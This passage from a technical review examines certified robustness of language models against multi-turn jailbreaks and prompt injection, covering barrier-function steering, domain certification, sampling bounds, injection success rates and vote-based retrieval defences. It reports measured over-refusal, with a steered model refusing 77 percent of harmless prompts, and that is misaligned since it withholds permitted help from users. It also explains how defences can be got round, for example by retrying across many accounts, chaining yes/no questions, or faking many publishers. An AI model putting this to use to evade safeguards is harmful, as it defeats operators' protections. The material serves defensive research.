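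Long conversations make the problem harder. According to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), self-attention has no finite gain over all possible inputs. On inputs of limited size, the known bound grows with the square root of the conversation's length, so it doubles when the conversation is four times as long. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* constructs a transformer whose gain is at most 1, but only for changes to the latest query, with the context held fixed. That bound doesn't cover an attacker's influence on the context, part of which the attacker has written in a chat.

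All these figures describe one pass through a network. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) studied change across turns. It gave models a rewriting task with fixed rules, such as a formal tone, and then sent messages that conflicted with them, such as a request for a personal anecdote. After each of eight turns, it measured how far the model's next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1. The divergence stabilized instead of growing.

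They also fitted a line to the changes between turns, and its slope estimates the gain. The estimate was close to zero for Llama-3.1-70B and −0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B. This is weaker evidence of a restoring force than it looks, because a series of unrelated random numbers would also give a gain near zero. With reminders of the goal, the estimate for the smaller model was −1.44, which would mean that the swings grow from turn to turn, but the data don't show this. Eight turns are too few for a reliable fit.

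The result still counts against the idea that divergence inevitably grows without bound in ordinary conversations. Restating the goal twice in simulated customer-service conversations also lowered average divergence by 6 to 12 percent. But no one in these experiments searched for the worst next message, so this is an average-case figure.

Results are worse in tests with attackers. In *SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, safety scores held steady for three or four turns and then dropped sharply. A gain above 1 would produce that pattern, but so would a gain of exactly 1 with a threshold, or an attacker who saves the harmful request for the end. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) attributes the drop in its own results to a combination of longer conversations and stronger late attacks. A cleaner test would change one early message, keep the later ones the same, and record whether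 the difference between the model's answers grows or shrinks.

### A certificate for several turns

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, published in August 2026, works with probabilities instead of a gain. Let p be the lowest probability that the conversation stays safe for one more turn, taken over every safe state and every message the attacker may send. Then

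probability of k safe turns ≥ p^k

The rule holds even if the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message, because p covers the worst message in the worst safe state. But the guarantee shrinks quickly with each turn, so with p = 0.95 it is 60 percent for ten turns and 36 percent for twenty. A guarantee of 90 percent over twenty turns requires p to be about 0.995.

To improve on this, the method groups similar conversation states into *modes*. It then bounds two probabilities separately, that of staying safely within a mode and that of moving safely to another. In the paper's example, a conversation of 20 turns changes mode three times. Staying is safe 98 percent of the time and changing 70 percent, so the guarantee is

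0.98^17 × 0.7^3 ≈ 24 percent

The paper compares this with 0.9^20, or 12 percent. However, p covers every kind of turn, so here it can't be above 0.7, and the simple rule gives at most 0.7^20, or 0.08 percent. Grouping the states therefore helps more than the example suggests, as long as only three turns change the mode. But the user chooses the subject, and an attacker who changes it on every turn brings the guarantee back to 0.08 percent.

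The second improvement assumes *safety persistence*. The safety margin is the distance from the current state to the nearest unsafe one. A system has (α, β)-persistence if, from any safe state and against any permitted attacker, with probability at least β, the next state is safe and its safety margin is at least 1 − α times the current one.

The heated room with |w| ≤ 1 and a limit of 3 degrees has this property with α = 1/3 and β = 1. If the room starts at the target temperature, the margin can fall within an hour from 3 degrees to no less than 2. Close to the limit, the halving reduces the difference from the target by more than the weather can increase it. If the difference grew by half every hour instead, a room 2 degrees from the target could be 4 degrees from it within the hour, and β would be zero. Persistence thus requires the system to recover from disturbances, which a low gain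 allows it to do.

Under the theorem, k turns are safe with probability at least β^k. β can't exceed p, because persistence requires the next state to be safe and also to keep enough margin. The bound therefore never improves on p^k, although the paper presents it as an improvement whenever β is above p. The reported values for Llama 2, 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p, must reflect how they were estimated. The method estimates β from about 100 random samples per mode, although the definition requires the property to hold against every permitted attacker.

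The combined bound has a similar problem. It equals the modes-only bound multiplied by β once for each change of mode, so it can't be higher than the modes-only bound. But the paper reports 0.36 for the combined bound and 0.34 for the modes-only bound.

The published figures are therefore safer to read as estimates than as certificates. They put the chance that a conversation stays safe for five turns at 28 percent for Vicuna-7B to 55 percent for GPT-4o, and for ten turns at 8 to 32 percent. Conversations stayed safe more often in tests, with GPT-4o staying safe in 62 percent of ten-turn attacks modelled on Crescendo. But these attacks followed fixed templates, and the paper cites the original, adaptive Crescendo as succeeding almost every time in under ten turns. The formal guarantee covers only messages within five character edits of a reference message, which excludes both versions of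 Crescendo.

### Correcting the state with a barrier function

Instead of certifying whatever the model does, a controller can intervene when the state nears danger. A *control barrier function* b assigns every state a number that is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it is unsafe. The controller must always be able to choose an action that satisfies

rate of change of b ≥ −αb

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, b may fall quickly. As b approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so a safe state can't cross the boundary.

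Robotics engineers can often write b down directly, for example as the distance to a wall. For text, b has to be learned from examples. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* trains a network to serve as b for whole conversations and blocks messages that would take its value below zero. *TRACE* (2026) reports that its training data came from four kinds of attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, so the learned boundary reflects those attacks.

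BarrierSteer, which Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) present in *Barrier Steering*, works inside the model, on its *activations*. These are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The researchers collected the activations at layer 20 for safe and unsafe answers and trained small networks to separate them. While the model writes, each token goes through four steps:

1. Read the current activations h(t) and compute b.
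2. If b is zero or more, change nothing.
3. Otherwise, take the movement since the previous token, h(t) − h(t−1), and find the closest movement u that satisfies the barrier condition.
4. Replace h(t) with h(t−1) + u and let the model continue.

Suppose b was 0.2 at the previous token and is now −0.3, and that b changes one for one with movement in its steepest direction. The model's internal state therefore moved by −0.5 in that direction. With α = 0.01, the condition requires a movement of at least 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. BarrierSteer replaces −0.5 with 0.003 and doesn't change movement in other directions, so b ends at 0.203.

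The calculation assumes full steerability, which means the controller can move the state in any direction by any amount. This is true in a sense, since software can overwrite activations. But the next state also depends on which token the model picks and on the entire conversation, so the theorem covers only one small step at a time. The theorem is also about the learned b, and Tran and colleagues say that the guarantee depends on b capturing the intended meaning of "safe" and doesn't extend to a strict worst-case guarantee about the text.

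The table gives attack success rates without and with BarrierSteer. The known attacks use the nine methods that supplied the training data, but on harmful requests that were not in that data. Training did not include the adaptive attack.

| Model | Known attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% |
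| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% |

These improvements are large but uneven, and each corrected token takes about 2.4 milliseconds longer. Known attacks never succeeded on Gemma, but the adaptive attack still worked more than half the time, and its success rate had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across five training runs.

A larger α makes the correction stronger. On Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 2.7 percent, but the model refused 77 percent of the harmless prompts in a test of excessive caution, up from 29 percent. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 56 to 38 percent. Even with α at 0.01, Qwen2's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 25 to 13 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that BarrierSteer preserves usefulness.

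### Does a hostile prompt fit the disturbance assumption?

An ordinary barrier function lets the state come as close to the boundary as it likes. Singh and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, add a penalty that becomes infinite before the boundary. Let c be the clearance, the toxicity threshold minus the current toxicity score, and let ε be the smallest clearance they will accept. One of their penalties is

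V = log(c / (c − ε))

With ε = 0.1, V is 0.4 at a clearance of 0.3, 2.4 at 0.11 and infinite at 0.1. A controller that keeps V finite therefore keeps the clearance above 0.1. The controller adjusts the numbers that represent the first token, which then influence the last token through attention.

The disturbance d enters through the same channel as the controller's correction u, so the model receives u + d. The size of d is at most δ. If δ is known, the controller can compensate by making u slightly larger. If δ is unknown, the clearance still stays above ε as long as δ is below a limit that Singh and colleagues derive.

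A user's message is not an error in u, so it doesn't fit this definition. Instead, it sets the starting state.

The theorem requires the state to start with a clearance above ε and to be moving in a suitable direction. With the settings in the paper, a prompt that starts at a clearance of 0.2 must already be gaining clearance at a rate of at least 0.115 per unit of time, where time stands for depth in the network. An attacker wants the clearance to shrink, and Singh and colleagues exclude prompts that fail either condition from the guarantee.

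The prompt's tokens also stay in the context and keep influencing the last token. The equations include this influence, so a hostile prompt that meets the starting conditions is covered, as long as the state remains where the controller can affect the score. But the equations assume a fixed number of tokens, and each new message in a conversation adds more. Every turn therefore amounts to a new start, and someone would have to check the conditions again. Influences that the equations leave out don't pass through the first token either, and the paper only sketches an argument for those.

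The starting conditions do have a practical advantage. Software can calculate both before the model writes anything, and could refuse any prompt that fails. It would then be enforcing the limit, whereas nothing enforces the assumption that every message lies close to a reference message. A harmful prompt with a low toxicity score would still pass.

Singh and colleagues tested the controller on a toy transformer with two tokens. With disturbances of up to 0.10 chosen to do damage, the score crossed the toxicity threshold in 18 percent of trials, compared with 55 percent for an ordinary barrier function. The clearance fell below 0.1 in 42 percent of trials. Without disturbances, it fell below 0.1 in 1.3 percent, probably because the simulation updates the correction in steps while the theorem assumes continuous control. The typical correction was 56 times as strong as the ordinary barrier function's,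 and the theorem sets no limit on its strength.

### Training against changed activations

A developer can also train the model itself to withstand changes to its activations. Two groups, led by Stephen Casper and Abhay Sheshadri, introduced this as *latent adversarial training* in 2024. Ordinary adversarial training searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. The latent version instead searches for changes to the activations that cause bad behaviour.

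*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) explains why the disturbance is applied to the model's activations instead of its input text. Activations represent high-level concepts more abstractly than text does, so robustness to changes in activations may last longer than robustness to particular prompts. One shift in the activations might correspond to many differently worded jailbreaks, including some that no tester has thought of. The paper applies the method to a personality questionnaire. It searches for shifts that push the model towards agreeing with an undesirable statement, and trains the model to keep disagreeing.

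*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a method with a stated bound to stop models from leaking information. A search takes eight steps to look for the most damaging change to the activations at four layers, which it may alter by a distance of at most 2.0. The model then learns to answer safely despite that change.

Training of this kind produces no certificate, because eight steps may miss the worst change. It is also unclear how a distance of 2.0 relates to anything a user can type. A change of that size, spread evenly over a layer of 4,096 numbers, alters each one by about 0.03. If a jailbreak moves the activations by 20, the training did not cover it. If a harmless rewording moves them by 1 and a real change of meaning moves them by 1.5, the bound is too large, and the model learns to ignore a difference that matters. Tramèr and colleagues found that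 classifiers of handwritten digits had learned to ignore such differences.

Later work has mostly reduced the computation the training needs or extended its uses. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a better trade-off between robustness and computation for language models used as classifiers. It leaves open-ended answers, the case that matters for chatbots, to future work.

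### Why bounded activations prove little

Activations that stay within a fixed range do not show that a model is stable. On one batch of text, Newhouse and colleagues found that the largest activation was 148,480 in their ordinary model and only 160 in the model whose gain they proved to be at most 10^264. That bound is too large to be a useful guarantee, even though the model's activations are small.

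Safe and harmful answers both produce activations inside the range, so being inside the range doesn't distinguish them. If no entry exceeds 160 in absolute value, two states can still differ by 320 in a single entry, while the boundary between safe and unsafe may be a distance of 3 from the current state. Safety depends on how far one turn can move the state compared with the distance to that boundary.

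*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* gives a sufficient condition of this kind. The effects of the attacker's edit, the variation in the model's reply and the normal movement of the conversation must add up to less than the margin. Suppose these effects are at most 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in each turn, and the margin starts at 3. The first turn is safe because the effects total at most 2, but it may leave a margin of only 1, in which case the condition fails for the second turn. According to the paper, the sum exceeds the margin in many practical settings, and the condition then guarantees nothing.

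A model's internal state can be stable without making its answer robust. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested models that reason in a few lists of numbers instead of written steps. In text models, these internal states were brittle and very sensitive to certain input patterns. In models that also handle pictures, the states could stay almost the same when the input changed, but they also had little influence on the final answer. It would be easy to certify that such a state stays stable, but the certificate would not protect the answer.

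The boundary has to be correct even when the movement is small and the margin is wide. BarrierSteer learned its boundary from whole answers labelled safe or unsafe, so every token of an unsafe answer counted as unsafe, including a polite opening that could equally begin a harmless one. The adaptive attack on Gemma may have succeeded because the harmful text came from activations on the "safe" side of the learned boundary, or because the correction moved the activations to that side without changing what the model wrote. Logging b before and after each correction during the successful attacks would help to show whether the boundary or the steering needs repair.

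## Guarantees that hold for every prompt

The certificates described so far assume a limit on what the attacker sends, but a chat window doesn't enforce such a limit. A developer can instead allow every prompt and limit the answers. The disturbance set then contains every prompt that fits in the context window, and the safety property is that certain answers are very unlikely for every one of them.

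A language model on its own can't have this property if even one jailbreak works on it. But the developer can put a check between the model and the user, and make it simple enough to reason about. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) do this in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* for assistants that deal with a single subject, such as a health service's chatbot that should not help with tax fraud.

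### A guide model that never sees the prompt

Their method, VALID, uses two models. L is a large general model that reads the prompt x and writes an answer y. G, the guide, is a much smaller model trained only on text about the permitted subject. G never reads the prompt. It only calculates how likely the answer would be as a piece of on-subject text. For each prompt, the system works as follows:

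1. L writes an answer y, which has N tokens.
2. The system calculates L(y|x), the probability that L gives exactly this answer to x, and G(y), the probability that G writes the same text.
3. If log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, the user receives the answer.
4. Otherwise the system discards it and returns to step 1. After T rejected answers, it declines to reply.

The developer chooses k and T. With k = 3, L may find the answer up to 2³ = 8 times as likely per token as G does. If M is the whole system, the theorem is

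M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y), for every prompt x

The proof considers two cases for a given prompt. If an answer fails the check, the user never receives it, so its probability is zero. If it passes, step 3 ensures that L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and the system has at most T chances to produce it. Neither 2^(kN) × G(y) nor T depends on the prompt, so no wording can raise the limit on the answer's probability.

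Suppose k = 3, T = 1 and answers have 20 tokens. For a good answer about headaches, L gives each token a probability of 1/2 and G gives it 1/16. The ratio is 8 per token, so the answer just passes. Then a jailbreak gets L to write advice on tax fraud, again with a probability of 1/2 per token. G has never read about tax and gives each token about 1/1,000, or 2^−10. The ratio is now about 500 per token, and the system rejects the answer. The theorem caps its probability at

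2^60 × 2^−200 = 2^−140 ≈ 7 × 10^−43

This text can pass the check only if the prompt makes L unlikely to write it, with an average probability of at most 1/128 per token. An attacker therefore has to make the desired answer less likely to get it accepted. A prompt that says "Repeat after me", followed by the forbidden text, fails because it makes L more likely to write that text.

### One answer at a time

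The cap applies to each complete answer separately, and the same advice can take countless forms. Adding up the caps for all forbidden answers of N tokens gives

chance of any forbidden answer ≤ 2^(kN) × T × chance that G writes one

In the example, 2^60 is about 10^18. To guarantee a total below 1 percent, the developer would have to know that G writes a forbidden 20-token answer less than once in 10^20 attempts, a rate too low to establish by sampling.

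Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the total is intractable, so they instead use the highest cap among a finite test set of off-subject answers and call it ε. If a system is certified at ε = 10^−5, no answer in the test set has a cap above 10^−5. Anyone with access to G can calculate the cap for a new answer, but the published ε covers only the test set.

Limiting the ratio for the whole answer, instead of for each token, would also limit the total. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing copyright risk, does this by adjusting the probabilities of each token so that no complete answer is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is under a safe model. If that number is 1,000 and the safe model writes something forbidden once in a million answers, the adjusted model does so at most once in a thousand. But the safe model also reads the prompt, so this guarantee holds for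 every prompt only if the one-in-a-million figure does.

The guarantee in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) has the same difficulty. The system draws answers from several models and tends to accept those to which enough of the models assign high probability. For any prompt and any definition of "unsafe", its risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models, where the developer chooses R and s. With R = 10 and an average risk of one in a million, the limit is one in 100,000. If a jailbreak that works across models raises the average to 50 percent, the limit is 500 percent and guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to be more useful against hidden backdoors than against jailbreaks.

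### The cost in good answers

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that the check refused 10 percent of on-subject texts. In all three cases, 95 percent of the off-subject texts then had a cap below 10^−10.

For the medical assistant, L was Llama-3-8B and G was a model with 184 million parameters. Training G took about two hours on eight H100 chips. The off-subject texts were answers to general knowledge questions. Certifying the system at ε = 10^−5 meant refusing 15 percent of good answers. Those good answers were reference answers from the data set, whereas a deployed system would have to evaluate L's output.

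Certification reduced usefulness on PubMedQA, a test on medical research papers. A question counted as correct only if L chose the correct option and the check accepted the reference answer. The score was 73.4 percent without a certificate, 66.7 percent at ε = 10^−5 and 47.7 percent at ε = 10^−10. Letting L try up to five times roughly halved the refusals for most values of k, while raising the cap only fivefold.

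The results were much worse on medical questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test. The score was 37.1 percent at ε = 1, which does not restrict the worst test answer, and 14.1 percent at 10^−10. G was trained on PubMedQA, and it rated many of the MMLU answers as more like off-subject text. In practice, "on-subject" means similar to the guide's training text, so a developer has to collect text in every style users will need.

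### Why a narrow subject helps

A general assistant has to discuss chemistry, crime novels and locks, so its guide would have to learn from text about all of them. Such a guide might assign burglary instructions the same probability as a good answer, 1/16 per token. The instructions would then pass the check, and with the earlier numbers their cap would be 2^−20, the same as the probability that the jailbroken L would write them without the check.

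A developer can describe a subject by collecting examples of it, without having to foresee every bad answer. The developer still has to decide which off-subject texts to guard against. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether an attacker would want the text and whether it could harm anyone. For "The sky is blue", the answer to both questions is no, so the model doesn't need to be guarded against repeating it. A love poem is also harmless, but the operator of a medical chatbot may want to forbid it if people would use the chatbot as a free poetry service.

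Harm is harder to describe because it depends on whether a statement is true and what the reader does with it. A sentence giving the wrong dose of paracetamol is on topic but dangerous, and a small guide model may find it as likely as the correct one. Emde and colleagues say that VALID can "shush" a model but probably can't align it.

Short answers are a weak point even when the check concerns only an answer's subject. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns, but a tax chatbot's check might also accept it as an answer to how often to shower. An attacker could exploit this by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, since "yes" fits any subject. Training L to repeat the question's subject in its answers would help. The medical tests mostly left out answers shorter than ten tokens.

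### Bounds for one prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer directly, but for a single prompt. The prompt, the model and its settings are fixed, and only the model's random choice of tokens varies. An *oracle*, which can be a classifier, a person or a list of forbidden words, labels each answer harmful or harmless.

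Their upper bound is a standard confidence interval for a proportion, the Clopper–Pearson interval. If all n sampled answers are harmless, the true probability of harm is, with 95 percent confidence, at most

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

When every sampled answer is harmless, the upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful answers is 26 percent for 12 answers and 0.37 percent for 1,000. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 36,900 harmless answers in a row.

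The new part is a certain, rather than statistical, lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. All possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and a branch's probability is the product of its token probabilities. The method searches for branches that the oracle labels harmful and adds up their probabilities. It assumes that an answer, once harmful, stays harmful however it continues. A poor search finds fewer harmful branches and gives a lower total, but the total never exceeds the true probability.

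In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed each method 1,000 generated tokens. Sampling found nothing harmful and gave an upper bound of 4.9 percent on the probability of a harmful answer. The search gave a lower bound of 0.00006 percent, which proves that the probability isn't zero but is about 80,000 times smaller than the upper bound. Sampling works better when harmful answers are common. For a request about robbing a bank, sampling gave a lower bound of 2.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, while the search gave less than a millionth of a percent. The oracle in that test looked for words such as "gun", so a refusal that mentioned guns would have counted as harmful.

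*BEAVER* (2025) calculates both bounds without sampling error and labels a prompt safe, risky or undecided, but it also checks only one prompt at a time.

None of these results extends to other prompts, because each prompt has its own probability of harm. A jailbreak is a prompt for which that probability is high, and one can exist even when the plain request gets harmless answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The theorem behind VALID avoids this problem because its limit doesn't depend on the prompt.

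Testing many prompts gives an average over prompts of that kind. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a calibration set to calculate an upper bound on average risk, as scored by a particular safety classifier. If 1,000 calibration prompts all score zero, the bound is 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, assuming that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues) bounds the risk for a distribution of whole conversations. An attacker doesn't draw from either distribution. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) states that its certificate doesn't cover attackers who adapt or a change in the kind of input.

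### What repetition does

Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. Over n attempts, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

This is 1 percent after 100 attempts, 10 percent after about 1,050 and 63 percent after 10,000.

Angell and colleagues measured the effect with 313 harmful requests and no jailbreaks. For each request, they compared one answer, in which the model always picked its most likely token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

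| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model labelled the answers, and repeating a request also gives that model more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63 percent of requests would appear to fail even for a perfectly safe model. Its error rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower than that, but labelling errors may still account for some of the increase.

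Each prompt i has its own chance of success, pᵢ. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the combined risk that at least one attempt succeeds as one minus the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). If 9,999 prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance and one has a 10 percent chance, the combined risk is about 11 percent, nearly all of it from that one prompt. The paper uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast the risk at a much larger scale. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts from a test of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk for 86 percent of misuse cases. The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones.

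### Limits that an operator can enforce

If a certificate caps the chance of a harmful answer at ε for every prompt, the chance over n attempts is at most nε. This holds even if the attacker changes the prompt after reading each answer. To keep the total below δ, the operator therefore has to limit the number of attempts to

n ≤ δ / ε

With ε = 1 in 10,000 and δ = 1 percent, that is 100 attempts. A bound for one prompt can't be used for this calculation, because the attacker can use a different prompt on the second attempt.

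The limit on attempts has to cover everything that gives the attacker a new answer, including the "regenerate" button and requests for several answers at once. It also has to apply per person rather than per account. Someone with 100 accounts and 100 attempts on each has 10,000 attempts, which raises the guaranteed bound on their total chance of success from 1 percent to 100 percent. If the harm is that a dangerous text becomes public at all, the operator has to count all users' attempts together.

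Emde and colleagues consider an operator who handles ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year, and can accept one off-subject answer from the test set per year. They recommend ε of about 10^−9. This meets the target for any single forbidden text, which would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average. But if the test set contained 1,000 texts, all at the cap, the average could reach 315 appearances a year. At ε = 10^−5, the level at which the medical assistant refused 15 percent of good answers, a single text could appear up to nine times a day if every request were an attack. Long off-subject texts usually have far smaller caps, like the 10^−43 in the tax example, and for those the number of possible wordings matters much more than the number of attempts.

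Repeated queries have also worked against the method that VALID adapts, which Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak introduced in 2023 to keep copyrighted material out of a model's output. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) reviews experiments in which an attacker could reliably get an image model protected by this method to copy a chosen work by repeatedly querying it. The paper criticises the attack's premise, because the attacker has to know the work already, but accepts the experiments as good evidence that the protection can fail.

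An operator could also set a different limit for each prompt. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) predict a minimum number of answers a model will give to a prompt before one is unsafe. Software could stop regenerating answers before reaching that number. The user can still rephrase the request, so the operator would also need to limit the total number of attempts.

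## Agents that read untrusted material

An agent that answers email or browses the web takes in new outside text at every step, as the heated room takes in a new draught every hour. An attacker can write a web page to do as much damage as possible, and one sentence can replace the agent's entire task, whereas a draught has no purpose and shifts the temperature by a degree or two.

There is no useful limit on how that sentence can be worded, but software can restrict who may write to each source, how many documents the agent reads for each task, which tools it may use and whether it may email people outside the company. An agent that reads only a calendar edited by staff therefore has a much smaller disturbance set than one that reads the open web.

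### How often injections succeed

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in the material they read. The table shows how often prompt injections still worked against Anthropic's Claude models. The late-2025 results for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the results for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's coverage of Anthropic's February 2026 report. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compares Opus 4.8 with Opus 5. Gray Swan is a security firm that tests AI models.

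| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan test | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan test | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan test | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
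| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and Anthropic has since called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external injection benchmark. These results are progress, but even if future attacks resemble the tested ones, zero successes in 129 scenarios are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.8 percent.

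An attack success rate applies only to the setting where it was measured. Opus 4.6 never failed in the coding test but usually failed eventually when it operated a screen. Coding isn't always safe either. VentureBeat reports that 7.03 percent of single attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in a coding environment, or 2.09 percent with safeguards.

The number of attempts affects an attacker's success rate as much as the setting does. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99 percent of the time. The measured rate was only 63 percent, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, a difference the single-attempt average doesn't show.

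An operator can limit how often a chatbot user retries an attack, but someone who plants an injection in a text doesn't need an account with the operator. Every agent that reads the text gives the attacker another attempt. If an email reached a million assistants and had a 0.01 percent chance of hijacking each one, it would hijack about 100.

### Letting each source vote

One alternative is to accept that some sources are malicious and limit how many there are. This suits assistants that look up passages in a document collection, a design called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a defence called RobustRAG. In its simplest form, for multiple-choice questions, it works as follows:

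1. Retrieve ten passages.
2. Ask the model the question ten times, each time with a different passage.
3. Return the most common answer.

A bad passage can contain any text at all, but it can change only one of the ten answers.

If an attacker gets two bad passages into the top ten, the two lowest-ranked passages drop out and eight good ones remain. If six of these lead to answer A and two to answer B, the attacker can raise B to at most four votes, and A still wins. If the good passages split five to three, the attacker can force a tie, so there is no certificate. In general, the winner's lead among the remaining good passages has to be larger than the number of bad ones.

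An attacker who can rewrite existing passages is more powerful, because each rewritten passage can move a vote from A to B. To be sure of winning after two rewrites, A must lead by more than four votes among the original ten. A vote of 7 to 3 could become a tie, while 8 to 2 could only become 6 to 4. The same rule works for an operator who sees ten votes and doesn't know which passages are bad. If the lead is more than four, two bad passages can't have decided the result.

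Simple voting fails for open questions because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" count as different answers. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to respond again using only those keywords. To certify the result, a tester works out which keywords the attacker could add or remove, runs the model on every possible combination, and takes the worst response.

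The threshold for keeping a keyword must exceed the number of bad passages. By default, it is a fifth of the answers other than "I don't know", up to a maximum of three. With ten such answers the threshold is two, so two bad passages could insert any word they liked. With five, one bad passage could do so. The published certification procedure tries only keywords from the good passages and would miss these insertions, so the certified rates for questions with few useful passages may be too high.

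A second version for open questions adds up the model's next-token probabilities across the passages. Each bad passage can shift the gap between two tokens' totals by at most one, so the tester can again calculate a limit on the attacker's influence.

With one bad passage in ten, Mistral-7B, a small open model, had these results on 100 questions of each type:

| Questions | Correct without an attack | Provably correct with any one bad passage |
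|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 81% | 71% |
| Short answer, keyword method | 71% | 38% |

Ordinary RAG answered 69 percent of the short-answer questions correctly but had no guarantee. When Xiang and colleagues planted an injection, its accuracy fell to 5 percent, while RobustRAG's keyword method scored 72 percent. If the certification is sound, RobustRAG's worst-case accuracy is between 38 and 72 percent. When five of ten passages were bad, the certified rate was zero.

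The defence took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Reading passages separately also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from several of them, such as which of two hotels is cheaper. Letting the model read three passages at a time removed a seven-point loss of accuracy in one test. But ten passages then form only four groups, so two bad passages can control half the vote.

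*PRA-RAG* (2026), a later method with a provable guarantee, draws several groups of three passages from the eight it retrieves and combines their representations. In its default tests, one of the eight passages is bad, so a random group of three avoids it 62.5 percent of the time. With two bad passages, only 36 percent of groups would be clean, so methods that read passages together still depend on the attacker controlling very few of them.

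These methods protect only the combined answer, not actions the model takes while reading. If each of the ten separate calls could send email, one bad passage might cause harm before the vote.

### When an attacker controls more sources

Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results of a trusted search engine. That is reasonable for popular questions, but an obscure product may have only two useful pages, in which case the attacker has to outnumber two pages instead of ten.

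Bad sources also tend to appear together, because someone who has learned how to get one page into the results can use the same method for several more. Honest websites can also copy a false claim from one another. Treating sources as independent can therefore understate the risk. If each of ten results had an independent 5 percent chance of being malicious, more than two would be malicious only about 1.2 percent of the time.

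An operator can make the limit more realistic by counting publishers instead of passages. For example, the software could accept only one passage from each publisher. This helps if setting up a new publisher is expensive or someone checks the publisher's identity, but much less if an attacker can pass as ten publishers by registering ten web addresses in an afternoon.

### Assuming that injected text looks ordinary

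A proposal from June 2026 keeps the language of control theory but limits the injected text itself. Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs*, treat the assistant's stored context as the state and untrusted text Δc as the disturbance. They assume that

ψ(Δc) ≤ ε

where ψ measures how unusual the text is, for example whether it changes the subject or contradicts itself. Three language models each write a response. A controller picks the one that has the most support in the stored context, agrees best with the other responses and changes the context least. If even that response would change the context too much, the controller restores an earlier version.

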